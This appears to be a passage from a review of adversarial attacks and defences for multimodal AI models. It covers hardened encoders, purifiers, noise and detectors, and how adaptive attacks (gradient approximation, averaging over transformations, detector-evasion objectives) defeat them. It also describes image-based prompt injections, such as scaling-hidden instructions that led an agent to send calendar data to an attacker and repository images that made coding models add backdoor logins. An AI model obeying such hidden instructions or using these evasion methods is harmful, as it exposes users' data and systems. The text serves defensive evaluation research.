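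The study attributes FARE's low scores to the requirement to stay close to CLIP's embeddings. That may be part of the reason, but AdvXLCLIP-L also had far more adversarial training than FARE's two passes over ImageNet. Training an encoder with FARE's loss on web-scale data would show how much the requirement itself lowers the scores, but the comparison includes no such encoder.

The study also argues that scale is not enough without text. It cites an encoder trained only on attacked ImageNet photographs, which scored just 7.3 on captions under the strong attack. But this encoder was smaller than the others and had much less training data, so its score can't show how well a web-scale encoder trained without text would do.

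Two larger encoders with the same kind of web-scale training allow a better comparison, because one of them then had further adversarial training on ImageNet. That encoder scored 43.9 on COCO under the strong attack, while the one without the ImageNet training scored 57.2. On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, they answered 21.0% and 42.3% correctly, respectively, without an attack. Training on class labels seems to narrow an encoder even after it has learned from captions at scale, much as it does in TeCoA.

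### Training the rest of the model

Adding attacked images to instruction tuning raised scores under the strong attack by a further 1.9 CIDEr points on captioning and 4.3 percentage points on question answering. In this stage, the robust encoder stays fixed, and only the connector and the language model learn from the attacked images, which are generated with three steps of PGD at 4/255.

The gain on questions looks real, since accuracy rose on all four sets, by 1.9 to 5.2 points. The gain on captions is less convincing, averaging 3.0 points on COCO and only 0.8 on the other collection. Under a single attack at 4/255, the extra training made almost no difference on either task. It also lowered scores on clean images by 4.0 points for captions and 2.4 percentage points for questions. For captions, the model therefore loses more on clean images than it gains under the strongest attack, so the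 training is not worthwhile for that task unless attacks are common.

The same training failed badly with the original CLIP. The average caption score on clean images dropped from 100.3 to 54.8, and both scores were zero under the strong attack. This is probably because the vectors of the attacked images no longer contained much usable information. The language model can't identify a dog from vectors that represent something else, so it may learn to rely less on the image.

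The study concludes that this kind of training requires robust visual features. But the failed runs kept CLIP's weights fixed, so they show only that the language model can't compensate for an encoder that isn't robust. TeCoA and FARE make CLIP more robust by changing those weights.

Training the encoder can also reduce robustness. When the researchers trained AdvXLCLIP-L along with the rest of the model, the caption score under the strong attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. The relatively short tuning seems to have undone some of the robustness from pretraining. Using more computation for the attacks helped little. Adding attacks to the earlier stage, in which the connector learns to match images with text, changed the scores by less than two points, and five PGD steps did no better than three.

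### The price on clean images

The drop in clean score varies widely between tasks. In the experiments by Schlarmann and colleagues, FARE trained at 4/255 lowered LLaVA's clean score by 8% on VQAv2 but by 26% on TextVQA, from 37.1% to 27.6%. TeCoA lowered the TextVQA score to 20.7%. An encoder that has learned to ignore small changes in brightness may lose some of the fine strokes that make up letters. The theory of Ilyas and colleagues also suggests that clean scores would fall, because robust training makes a model give up fragile patterns that are useful on ordinary images.

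Accuracy can fall even more on unusual kinds of images. With FARE, CLIP's classification accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.6% to 18.3%, slightly below its accuracy with TeCoA. LLaVA's F1 score on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about which objects a photograph contains, also fell from 0.845 to 0.763. Its score on science questions with images fell by only about two percentage points.

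Large-scale training avoids much of this loss of accuracy. LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L scored 120.3 on clean COCO images, one point below LLaVA with the original CLIP. It answered 39.0% of TextVQA questions correctly, compared with 42.9% with the original CLIP and 31.0% with FARE. If a company's receipts or screenshots resemble this test, replacing the original CLIP with FARE would lose more than a quarter of the correct answers, while replacing it with AdvXLCLIP-L would lose less than a tenth.

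### Larger perturbations, patches and readable text

FARE, DAFT and the instruction tuning with AdvXLCLIP-L were all trained on perturbations of at most 4/255, and their protection weakens steadily against larger ones. DAFT's average caption score dropped from 32.7 at 4/255 to 20.6 at 8/255. Attacks that try to make the model output an exact sentence never succeeded against FARE at 4/255 in the 2024 tests. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* found that they largely succeeded against FARE at 8/255, while AdvXLCLIP-L still suppressed them at that size. The best transfer attacks on closed models use perturbations of 16/255, larger than in any of these caption or question tests.

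Jailbreaks are an apparent exception. Schlarmann and colleagues ran the image attack of Qi and colleagues against LLaVA and counted how many of 40 harmful requests the model complied with:

| Encoder (training budget) | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE (4/255) | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

With a hardened encoder, altering the image had little effect for perturbations up to 32/255, eight times the limit used in training. The researchers warn that this result may overestimate the protection, since a better attack could do more. The model also complied with about a third of the requests without any attack. Changing the encoder is unlikely to fix this, because refusals depend on the language model.

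None of these tests use patches. The attacks used in training can change each colour value by only a few steps on the 0–255 scale, while a patch can change the values it covers by up to 255. A hardened encoder might still resist some patches, but its training gives no reason to expect this. A developer worried about patches would have to include them in the training attacks.

Readable text is a different problem, because an encoder that accurately represents a written instruction is working as intended. FARE even trains the hardened encoder to reproduce the original encoder's embedding of each image, including any text in it. The encoders that read poorly might pass on fewer of an attacker's words, but they would also lose text from the user's documents. AdvXLCLIP-L reads almost as well as ordinary CLIP, so LLaVA is probably about as exposed to written instructions with this encoder as it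 was with CLIP.

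## Defence experiments that filter or check the input

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still clean its input or check it for signs of an attack. Such defences often do well in their developers' own tests, but they tend to lose most of their effect once an attacker takes them into account.

### Cleaning the image

A cleaning defence puts a function $g$ in front of the model, which then answers from $g(x)$ instead of $x$. The function should keep the picture's content and remove the perturbation. A simple example is saving the image as a JPEG, which discards fine detail that people hardly notice. A perturbation of a few brightness steps consists mostly of such detail.

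Diffusion purification uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise from pictures step by step. The defence first adds noise of its own:

$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{a}\,x+\sqrt{1-a}\;z, \quad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

Here $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise, ideally along with the perturbation, and fills in what a natural picture would probably contain. If the defence adds too much noise, the model may also change real details, such as the letters on a parking sign.

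*CoDefend* (2025) combines diffusion purification with an optimised prompt to protect multimodal models. It describes the simplest cleaning methods as efficient but often less effective against adaptive attacks. Few researchers have worked on diffusion as a defence. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) catalogues 50 papers, of which only four propose defences. It also includes a group of attacks on image classifiers that aim to evade purifiers.

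The clearest measurements come from image classifiers. PixelDefend, a purifier from 2018, replaces each picture with a similar one that is more probable according to an older kind of image generator. Its developers reported 46% accuracy on small photographs attacked with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced this to 9% in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

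PixelDefend's developers had considered an attack through the purifier impractical, because it takes a lot of computation and the gradient fades away over the purifier's many steps. Athalye and colleagues avoided the problem with an approximation. A good purifier returns an image very similar to the one it receives, so they computed the gradient as if the purifier changed nothing:

$$\nabla_x L\big(F(g(x)),y\big)\approx \nabla_u L\big(F(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

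At each step, the attacker purifies the current image, computes the model's gradient at the purified version and applies the change to the unpurified one. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the attack still succeeds over many steps. The same approximation works for JPEG compression, whose rounding has no useful gradient. Fixed crops and changes of size do not need the approximation. They are differentiable, so the attacker can treat them as part of the model, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains.

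### Adding random noise

A random transformation alters each input differently, for example by shifting it, resizing it or adding noise. The attacker cannot know exactly which pixels the model will receive, so a finely tuned perturbation may stop working.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* tested adding uniform or Gaussian noise to the images given to LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder. Without protection, this model scores close to zero under the study's strong attack at 8/255. The noise raised its scores to levels the study calls comparable with robust models, and left results on clean images largely intact. "Comparable" covers a wide range here, since the hardened models in the study had average caption scores between about 7 and 44 under this attack.

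To see what the noise does inside the model, the researchers also compared the visual vectors of each attacked image with those of its clean version. As they added more noise to the attacked image, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.71, so the noise undoes only part of the attack's effect. In the adversarially trained model, the similarity was about 0.95 with or without noise.

In the basic setting, the attacker has the model's weights but does not know what the user does to the image before the model receives it. In a harder test, the attacker knows that the user adds noise and roughly how much, and averages the loss over several noisy copies. The defence still helped substantially in this test.

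However, the study states that the gains do not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers and recommends noise only as a black-box defence. This is difficult to reconcile with the harder test. Athalye and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the weights, the defence and the distribution of its random changes, but not the particular change it will draw. The attacker in the harder test fits this definition. The attack may have averaged over too few copies or stopped too early. The safest reading is that noise helps against attackers who have not prepared for it. The noise defence also lacks the vote and the guarantee of randomised smoothing.

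### Averaging out the randomness

Athalye and colleagues attack random defences with a method called expectation over transformation. If $T$ is the distribution of random changes $t$, the attacker estimates the average gradient from $k$ random copies:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(F(t(x)),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(F(t_i(x)),y\big)$$

A gradient computed from a single copy partly reflects details specific to that copy, and the gradient from the next copy may change the image in a different direction. Averaging the gradients keeps the changes that work on most copies. If the errors are independent, averaging over ten copies reduces the error of the estimate to about a third of the error from one copy, but takes ten times the computation per step.

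One defence that Athalye and colleagues broke resizes each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at random in a frame of 331 by 331. This allows 12,528 different arrangements. The defence's developers called an attack on a larger set of arrangements "computationally impossible" and tested attacks on only a small fixed set. The strongest of these left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. Athalye and colleagues instead drew new arrangements at each step of their attack, and accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. An attacker therefore needs to try only a sample of the arrangements.

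In all, they examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, each of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. The networks still had adversarial inputs close to the original images, but the gradients no longer led an ordinary attack to them. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. For some of the defences, they also give the accuracy that the developers had measured under attack:

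| Defence | Developers' attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Compression, cropping and similar, best of five | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Purification with PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Coarser encoding of pixel values | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Adversarial training by the method of Mądry and colleagues alone kept 47% accuracy, more than the 30% in the last row. The combined defence was trained against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not improve its robustness.

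According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), research on random defences must now check that a defence's success does not come from obfuscated gradients. The 2018 experiments used image classifiers, but the same mathematics applies to a multimodal model. The attacker replaces the loss for a label with the loss for a whole answer, and each gradient takes more computation because the model is larger. M-Attack averages over random crops to improve transfer, so its images would probably still work against a defence that crops the input.

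### Detecting an attacked image

A detector leaves the image as it is and decides whether to accept it. One approach is to alter the image slightly and measure how far the encoder's output moves. With encoder $\phi$ and alteration $t$, the score could be

$$D(x)=1-\cos\big(\phi(x),\,\phi(t(x))\big)$$

and the system would flag any image whose score exceeds a threshold. *AGC* (2026) describes a defence for CLIP called TTP, which adds padding around the image and uses the resulting shift in its features to identify an attack. TTP then processes the attacked images with a more robust procedure.

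The noise experiment on LLaVA gives some support to this idea, because noise moved the features of attacked images further than those of clean ones. But *AGC* also describes TTC, a defence that assumes instead that attacked images are deceptively stable. Both may be true for different attacks and amounts of noise, in which case a threshold chosen for one attack could fail to detect another.

An attacker who knows the detector can include its score in the objective:

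$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(F(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\,D(x+\delta)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. Averaging over transformations may be enough to evade a detector that checks for disagreement, even without the extra term, because it favours perturbations that cause the same wrong answer on every altered copy.

Some detectors fail even when the attacker doesn't know about them. Athalye and colleagues examined one that measures the distances between an input and its neighbours. They attacked the classifier without trying to evade the detector, which still missed images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, and accuracy fell to 5%.

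Another kind of detector compares the image with text, for instance by asking a second model whether a caption or proposed action fits the picture. This works only if the attack doesn't also mislead the second model. In web-agent tests by Wu and colleagues, such a check slightly reduced the attack's success when the second model received a clean caption, but increased it when that model received the attacked caption.

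### Separating instructions from content

None of these methods is likely to stop a readable instruction in an image. A good purifier preserves text, and the text stays readable when the detector adds padding. The system instead needs a rule that treats the user's requests as instructions and anything in a picture, web page or recording only as information.

A developer can state this rule in the prompt or train the model to follow it. The oncology study by Clusmann and colleagues tested a much vaguer rule, a prompt reminding the model to act ethically, which helped only one of the four models. Training may help more. Wu and colleagues guess that such training is why GPT-4o resisted their captioner attack better than GPT-4V.

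A model that has learned a rule to ignore instructions in images may still break it, because the image and the user's request pass through the same layers. The rule also does not cover false information. The text "This bay is empty" contains no instruction, so a model can follow the rule perfectly and still believe the text.

A program outside the model can enforce some limits more reliably. For example, it can require the user's approval before an agent sends an email, whatever the agent has read. This protects against unwanted actions but not against wrong descriptions. Users who must approve many harmless actions may also stop reading the requests.

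The 2026 web-agent benchmark by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues is the most direct recent test of such defences. Attackers who knew the defence and could revise their pop-ups succeeded about 92% of the time.

The 2026 study of noise on LLaVA also re-tested four prompt changes that had seemed to protect multimodal models from perturbed images. Two added a warning that the image might be, or certainly was, adversarially perturbed, and the other two put random characters or sentences before the question. The original test used a single attack with one correct answer. Under the 2026 study's stronger attack, the changed prompts barely helped the ordinary model but gave some additional protection to models with a hardened encoder. Independent re-tests of purifiers and detectors on multimodal models seem to be much rarer.

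### Filters for clips that a video model overlooks

In *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) examine whether defences against perturbations also help when a video model overlooks a visible harmful clip. They define an input-level defence as one that changes the pixels of frames the model has already sampled. An observation-level attack exploits how the model reduces a video to a small amount of data, so that the harmful content never reaches the language model in usable form. It does not depend on small, bounded perturbations.

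The attack can work by omission, where the model samples few or none of the harmful frames, or by suppression, where the harmful content is in every sampled frame but the model loses it during later processing. If $S$ is the set of sampled frames and $H$ the set of harmful ones, perfect omission means

$$S\cap H=\varnothing$$

A filter that works only on $S$ cannot restore frames that are not in it.

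Zhu and colleagues tested three omission attacks and two suppression attacks. Two of the omission attacks manipulate samplers that choose frames by their relevance to the user's question, and the third replaces a short part of the video. One suppression attack places a harmful clip in a corner of the frame, and the other overlays it transparently on the whole frame. Cao, Song and colleagues had used the replacement, corner and overlay attacks in earlier tests of video summaries.

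The researchers combined the five attacks with five open models, eleven defences and three kinds of content (crime, pornography and violence). This gave 825 combinations with 100 videos each. The models received 32 frames per video and had to say whether it contained the harmful content. Every video had already fooled the undefended model, so the detection rate without a defence was zero by construction. The average rates with a defence were:

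| Group | Harmful videos detected |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-32B | 8.2% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 7.9% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 2.4% |
| ShareGPT4Video-8B | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 0.1% |
| Omission attacks | 4.9% |
| Suppression attacks | 3.0% |
| Ten image defences | 4.2% |
| VideoPure, a video defence | 3.4% |

Overall, the defences recovered about 4% of the videos. The choice of defence explained 3.1% of the variation in the results, compared with 25.4% for the choice of model. Detection was slightly better against omission attacks, probably because they sometimes left a few harmful frames in the sample.

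Even the 4% may overstate what the defences achieve. All the videos had fooled the model once, but some may have done so only narrowly, so almost any change to the frames could reverse a few answers. Saving the frames again without a defence would show how many answers change anyway. The researchers also counted refusals as detections. The results table appears to contain a copying error, because diffusion purification and a patch remover have identical rates in all 15 tests on LLaVA-Video-7B. Correcting it would hardly change the averages.

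Some of the filters seem to remove the harmful content that a moderator needs the model to find. Zhu and colleagues used a separate image encoder to measure how closely the frames matched a description of this content. Under the suppression attacks, diffusion purification lowered the match by 18.0% and VideoPure lowered it by 29.3%. A purifier may treat a faint transparent clip as noise and remove it.

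VideoPure estimates the motion between neighbouring frames and cleans the frames together. But the sampled frames can be seconds apart, in which case the estimated motion does not match any real movement.

To find out at which stage the models miss the clips, the researchers reduced or removed the compression of visual tokens. They tested this change against the two suppression attacks, combined with diffusion purification and the patch remover. The average detection rate rose from 4.8% to 11.0%, which supports the view that compression discards some of the evidence. VideoLLaMA3's detection rate rose by 28 percentage points for pornography but fell by four for violence. The LLaVA models still missed most of the clips, even with four times as many visual tokens per frame.

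### Cost, false alarms and ordinary images

Many of these defences also affect users whose images nobody has attacked:

| Defence | Extra computation | Risk with ordinary input |
|---|---|---|
| Compression or random noise | Almost none | Lost detail |
| Diffusion purification | Many runs of a second network | Redrawn details |
| Several altered copies | At least one encoder run per copy | Depends on how the system combines the copies |
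| Detector | Usually another encoder run | False alarms |
| Instruction separation | Little or none | Ignoring text the user wants the model to follow |

Processing several altered copies can also improve accuracy on clean images. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) presents A-TPT, which adjusts CLIP's text prompts for each image. With one version of CLIP, A-TPT raised average clean accuracy from 61.4% to 63.0%. On ImageNet and its variants, accuracy under attack averaged 35.8%, compared with 0.3% for unprotected CLIP. How well A-TPT would protect CLIP in practice depends on whether the attacker can also optimise through the adjustment.

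However, these defences slow the system down. *SS-TPT* (2026) describes a common trade-off in which using more copies improves robustness but reduces the number of images a system can process in a given time. *AGC* adds that several of these methods, including TTP and TTC, compute gradients for every image they defend. This extra computation would matter much more in a product that answers millions of questions than in a laboratory.

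False alarms can make an accurate detector impractical. Suppose one image in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images. It would raise about 110 false alarms for each attack it catches. This may be acceptable if flagged images only go through a slower cleaning step, but if the system rejects them, most of the people it turns away will have done nothing wrong.

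The video study does not measure false alarms, because every video in it contains harmful content. A defence that made the model answer "yes" to everything would have scored perfectly.

### What a convincing test includes

A single successful attack can refute a claim of robustness, but any number of failed attacks may only mean that the attacks were poor. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend specific claims that other researchers can test, and several checks on the attack itself. Together with the problems in the later experiments, their advice suggests the following requirements:

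- The researchers state the perturbation budget and what the attacker knows. At a minimum, the attacker should know the model's architecture and how its developers trained it, and be able to send it queries.
- They finish the defence first and then design an attack against it. The attack computes gradients through every filter, or through a good approximation, and averages over any randomness. If they change the defence afterwards, they need a new attack.
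- They do not limit the attacker's computation artificially. A defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one has not made the model more robust. A graph of success against the number of steps shows whether the attack had finished improving. The targeted attack on OpenFlamingo, for example, was still improving after hundreds of steps.
- They check that the attack works properly. It should succeed more often with a larger perturbation budget and always succeed with no limit. Many small steps should work better than one large step, and access to the weights should work better than transfer. If random search finds adversarial inputs that the gradient attack misses, the gradient attack is faulty.
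- They try several attacks and count an image as safe only if it survives all of them. Two attacks that each fool the model on a different half of the images leave 50% accuracy when reported separately, but 0% together.
- They run the complete defence on ordinary inputs and report its accuracy, false alarms and running time. These inputs should include documents and screenshots, where a filter can damage small letters, and harmless videos if the defence is for moderation.

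## Evidence from deployed systems

Security researchers have used images to hijack publicly available AI products. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish how often injected instructions succeed against their models, and their newest models resist nearly all the attacks in these tests. However, the published rates combine images with other material, so they don't show how well a model resists instructions in images.

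### Text that appears only when the image shrinks

Many products shrink a large image before passing it to the model. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates pictures that look harmless to the user but contain a hidden instruction to the model, which becomes legible only in the smaller version.

Each pixel of the small image is a weighted sum of pixels in the upload:

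$$y_j=\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i$$

Here $x_i$ are the pixels of the upload, $y_j$ is a pixel of the small image, and the weights $w_{ji}$ depend on the scaling method. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, copies one pixel and ignores those around it. If it shrinks a 3,360 by 3,360 pixel picture to the 336 by 336 that LLaVA-1.5 takes, the model receives one pixel in a hundred. An attacker who changes only those pixels controls the whole image the model receives, while a person looking at the upload mostly sees the other 99%.

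Another common method, bicubic interpolation, combines 16 pixels and gives some of them much more weight than others. A version that always uses 16 pixels, however much the image shrinks, still ignores 84% of the upload in this example. Because the weights are fixed, an attacker can find suitable changes by least squares, for instance by solving

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|D(x+\delta)-y_{\text{hidden}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\delta\|_2^2$$

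where $D$ is the shrinking step, $y_{\text{hidden}}$ is the picture that contains the instruction, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the attacker wants to preserve the original. Trail of Bits hid its changes in the dark areas of a picture.

The attack needs no gradients from the model, but the attacker must know how the product shrinks images, because software libraries do this differently. Trail of Bits identified each product's method using test images such as checkerboards and concentric circles.

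The attack worked on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and another company's agent, Genspark. In the most serious demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool an image, and the tool sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The researchers had connected the tool to Zapier, a service that links applications, and the demonstration also relied on Zapier's default configuration, which approved every action without asking the user. A confirmation step would at least have shown the user an unexpected request to send an email.

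Trail of Bits doesn't report how many attempts it made or how many failed, so these demonstrations show that the attack was possible in August 2025 but not how often it succeeds. Trail of Bits also says the problem extends far beyond the products it names, but it doesn't list any others.

The mismatch between what the user sees and what the model receives is easier to fix than most weaknesses of multimodal models. Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or show the user the exact image that the model will receive. Vertex AI Studio instead displayed the full-size picture. A preview helps only if somebody looks at it, and an agent that collects images from websites by itself may have no one watching. Trail of Bits therefore considers it more important that text in an image can never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit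 consent.

*Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a follow-up talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe in 2025, extended the idea from shrinking images to other kinds of preprocessing, including changes to audio. A product that resamples or compresses a recording could, in principle, give the model something that the user never heard.

### Images in code repositories

Programmers increasingly ask models to write code using public repositories, which contain images as well as text. DeepKeep (2026), which sells protection for AI systems, announced an attack called InkJect that hides instructions in such images. The model finds the image in the repository while working on a legitimate request, without the user uploading it, then reads and follows the instructions.

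In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page on a website. The model also added a member login with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker full access to the site's back end. DeepKeep lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.2 as susceptible, and says it informed both companies.

The announcement says that success rates varied between models but doesn't give the rates or the number of attempts, so InkJect might work almost every time or once in several hundred tries. DeepKeep's chief technology officer says that the company manipulated models that would refuse the same kind of attack as text. This would be an important finding if the researchers gave the same instruction both ways, on the same tasks, and counted the results, but the announcement contains no such comparison.

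The success of injections against these models is not surprising. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, published by The Decoder, reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which a strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. InkJect adds a route through images, which security software that scans text may never examine. DeepKeep found that distorting the writing in an image was enough to defeat scanners that do read images, although the models could still read it.

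DeepKeep's announcement also understates the academic research on this kind of attack, which it says amounts to little more than a single paper. Researchers had been testing agents with altered product photographs, pop-ups and image patches since 2024. The company's claim that existing security architecture has no way to detect the attack also goes too far. A scanner may miss the instruction, but a programmer who reviews the changes would almost certainly notice an entire login system on an information page. A smaller change, such as one weakened check in a long file, would be much harder to notice.

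Hyrax (2026), which also sells security software, recommends watching the agent's behaviour to defend against Ghostcommit, a similar attack on coding agents. A system could raise an alarm when an agent opens a file of passwords during a task unrelated to configuration. Hyrax also recommends giving agents only temporary credentials, so that there is little worth stealing. Both measures work whether the instruction reached the model through an image, a web page or a comment in the code.

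### What the developers measure

Developers publish their own tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported two tests for Claude Opus 5 that involve what the model sees on a screen:

- In the computer-use test, the model operates a graphical desktop. An automated attacker called Shade, built by Gray Swan, makes 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios.
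- In the browser test, the model works in 129 web environments and encounters the attacks in screenshots or in the text of the page. Professional testers wrote the attacks, and each environment gets ten attempts.

Anthropic ran both tests with and without additional safeguards. On the desktop, the safeguard was a set of probes that inspect incoming material and flag anything resembling an injected instruction. In the browser, it was "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The table shows the share of successful attempts and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models used extended reasoning.

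| Model | Desktop, no safeguards | Desktop, probes | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7) | 5.11% (8) | 31.5% (81) | 0.08% (1) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% (4) | 0.46% (3) | 29.7% (71) | 0% (0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4) | 1.46% (4) | 0.93% (9) | 0% (0) |

The share of attempts that succeed makes the desktop probes look more useful than they are. Opus 5 failed in only one scenario, both with and without probes. Attacks in that scenario succeeded 7.5% of the time without probes and 3.5% with them. An attacker with 200 tries will almost certainly succeed at either rate. The probes would matter more if a failed attempt alerted someone who could stop the attacker.

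Auto mode did much better in the browser, where none of 1,290 attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. These were ten attempts in each of 129 environments, and attempts in the same environment aren't independent. It is therefore more cautious to use 129 as the sample size, and zero successes in 129 environments is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic doesn't say whether the testers designed their attacks to get past auto mode. This matters because attackers who knew the defence succeeded about 92% of the time in the web-agent benchmark by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues. The difference may be due partly to better models and safeguards and partly to weaker attacks. The results also don't include how often auto mode blocks harmless actions.

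The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, overstates the evidence. The article also reports that OpenAI conceded the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

A model's resistance also varies widely between settings. Mythos 5 was almost as robust as Opus 5 on the desktop, but without safeguards it failed about eight times as often in the browser. A company that uses a model in a browser learns little from a low failure rate on a desktop test.

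Anthropic's models have become more resistant to attack on the desktop test. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% (11 of 14 scenarios) without safeguards and 57.1% (8 of 14) with them. Five months later, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in one of 14 scenarios.

Some of this improvement may come from an outdated attacker. In a related coding test, Anthropic tuned Shade on earlier models and then used it on the new ones. For the desktop test, Anthropic says the attacker was tuned on the test scenarios but doesn't specify against which models. If they were also earlier models, the desktop figures measure how well attacks transfer to Opus 5, and an attack tuned on Opus 5 itself might succeed more often.

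The browser figures cannot be compared over time in the same way. In an earlier browser test with 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic found an attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4% with its improved safeguards. The 31.5% rate for the later Opus 4.8 is probably higher because the attacks were harder.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a successor to Opus 5, reports similar or better results on every injection test it includes, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances. Anthropic announced two newer models in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

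### Different tests, different rankings

OpenAI's internal test covers malicious instructions in any outside content that an agent reads. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the rates for two other GPT-5.6 models and notes that such figures are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

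Both OpenAI and Anthropic also use a benchmark from Gray Swan, which collected attacks from a public competition. It covers coding, computer use and other tools, and estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The two companies used different selections of attacks. All the figures are success rates in percent:

| Model | OpenAI's internal test, one attempt | Gray Swan, 15 attempts, 1,130 attacks (Anthropic) | Gray Swan, 15 attempts, 1,810 attacks (OpenAI) |
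|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 2.0 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21 | – | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77 | 20.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32 | 30.4 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94 | 43.9 | – |

The three GPT-5.6 models rank in opposite orders in OpenAI's test and Gray Swan's. Luna is the most robust in the first and by far the least robust in the second. One possible reason is that OpenAI both trains and tests its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. A model may learn to resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red produces without becoming equally resistant to attacks by people. Astra also had this kind of training, so its 8.5% is probably a better guide to its robustness than its 0.21%.

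Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's selection seems to be harder. Sol, the only model tested on both selections, scored 27.0% on OpenAI's and 20.0% on Anthropic's. If the same ratio held for Astra, its rate on Anthropic's selection would be about 6%, still three times that of Opus 5, but this is a rough guess from a single model. The safeguards also differed. Anthropic tested Claude without safeguards and its competitors' models through their public interfaces, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards.

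The results for Sol also show that repeated attempts are not independent. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time in Anthropic's figures. With independent attempts, the rate after 15 would be

$$1-(1-0.031)^{15}\approx 0.38$$

but the measured rate was 20.0%. Some scenarios must be much easier to break than others, and a developer who finds out which ones could block those actions outright.

Evidence about Google's models is thinner and comes largely from Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic included Gemini 3.1 Pro in its Gray Swan comparison but warns that the result is not comparable, because participants in the competition had attacked that model. On an older Gray Swan benchmark, Gemini models failed within 100 attempts in up to 75.6% of cases, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of another Anthropic system card.

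None of these tests reports a separate rate for images. The desktop test comes closest because the model works through a graphical interface. The browser test combines screenshots with page text, and Gray Swan's benchmark combines three kinds of agent. In another part of the Astra card, OpenAI tests the model on forbidden requests that combine text and pictures. That test measures whether the model responds safely to a user's harmful request, so it provides little evidence of how the model handles an instruction that someone else has hidden in a picture. A developer could present each attack twice, once as text and once as an image, and publish both rates.

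OpenAI also tested a confirmation policy on ordinary office tasks made deliberately confusing with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy sets out when the model should ask for the user's approval. Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases with the policy and 6.8% without it. The model has to apply the policy itself, so it can overlook a case that a program outside the model would catch.

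### Attacks on real users

Trail of Bits and DeepKeep describe demonstrations, in which no criminal stole data. News coverage can make such demonstrations look like real attacks. In the headline of *AI chatbot users beware*, TechRadar says that hackers are now hiding malware in images, but the article describes Trail of Bits' calendar demonstration. To confirm a malicious attack, an investigator would need the altered image, a record of what the model did after receiving it, and some evidence that a person planted it on purpose.

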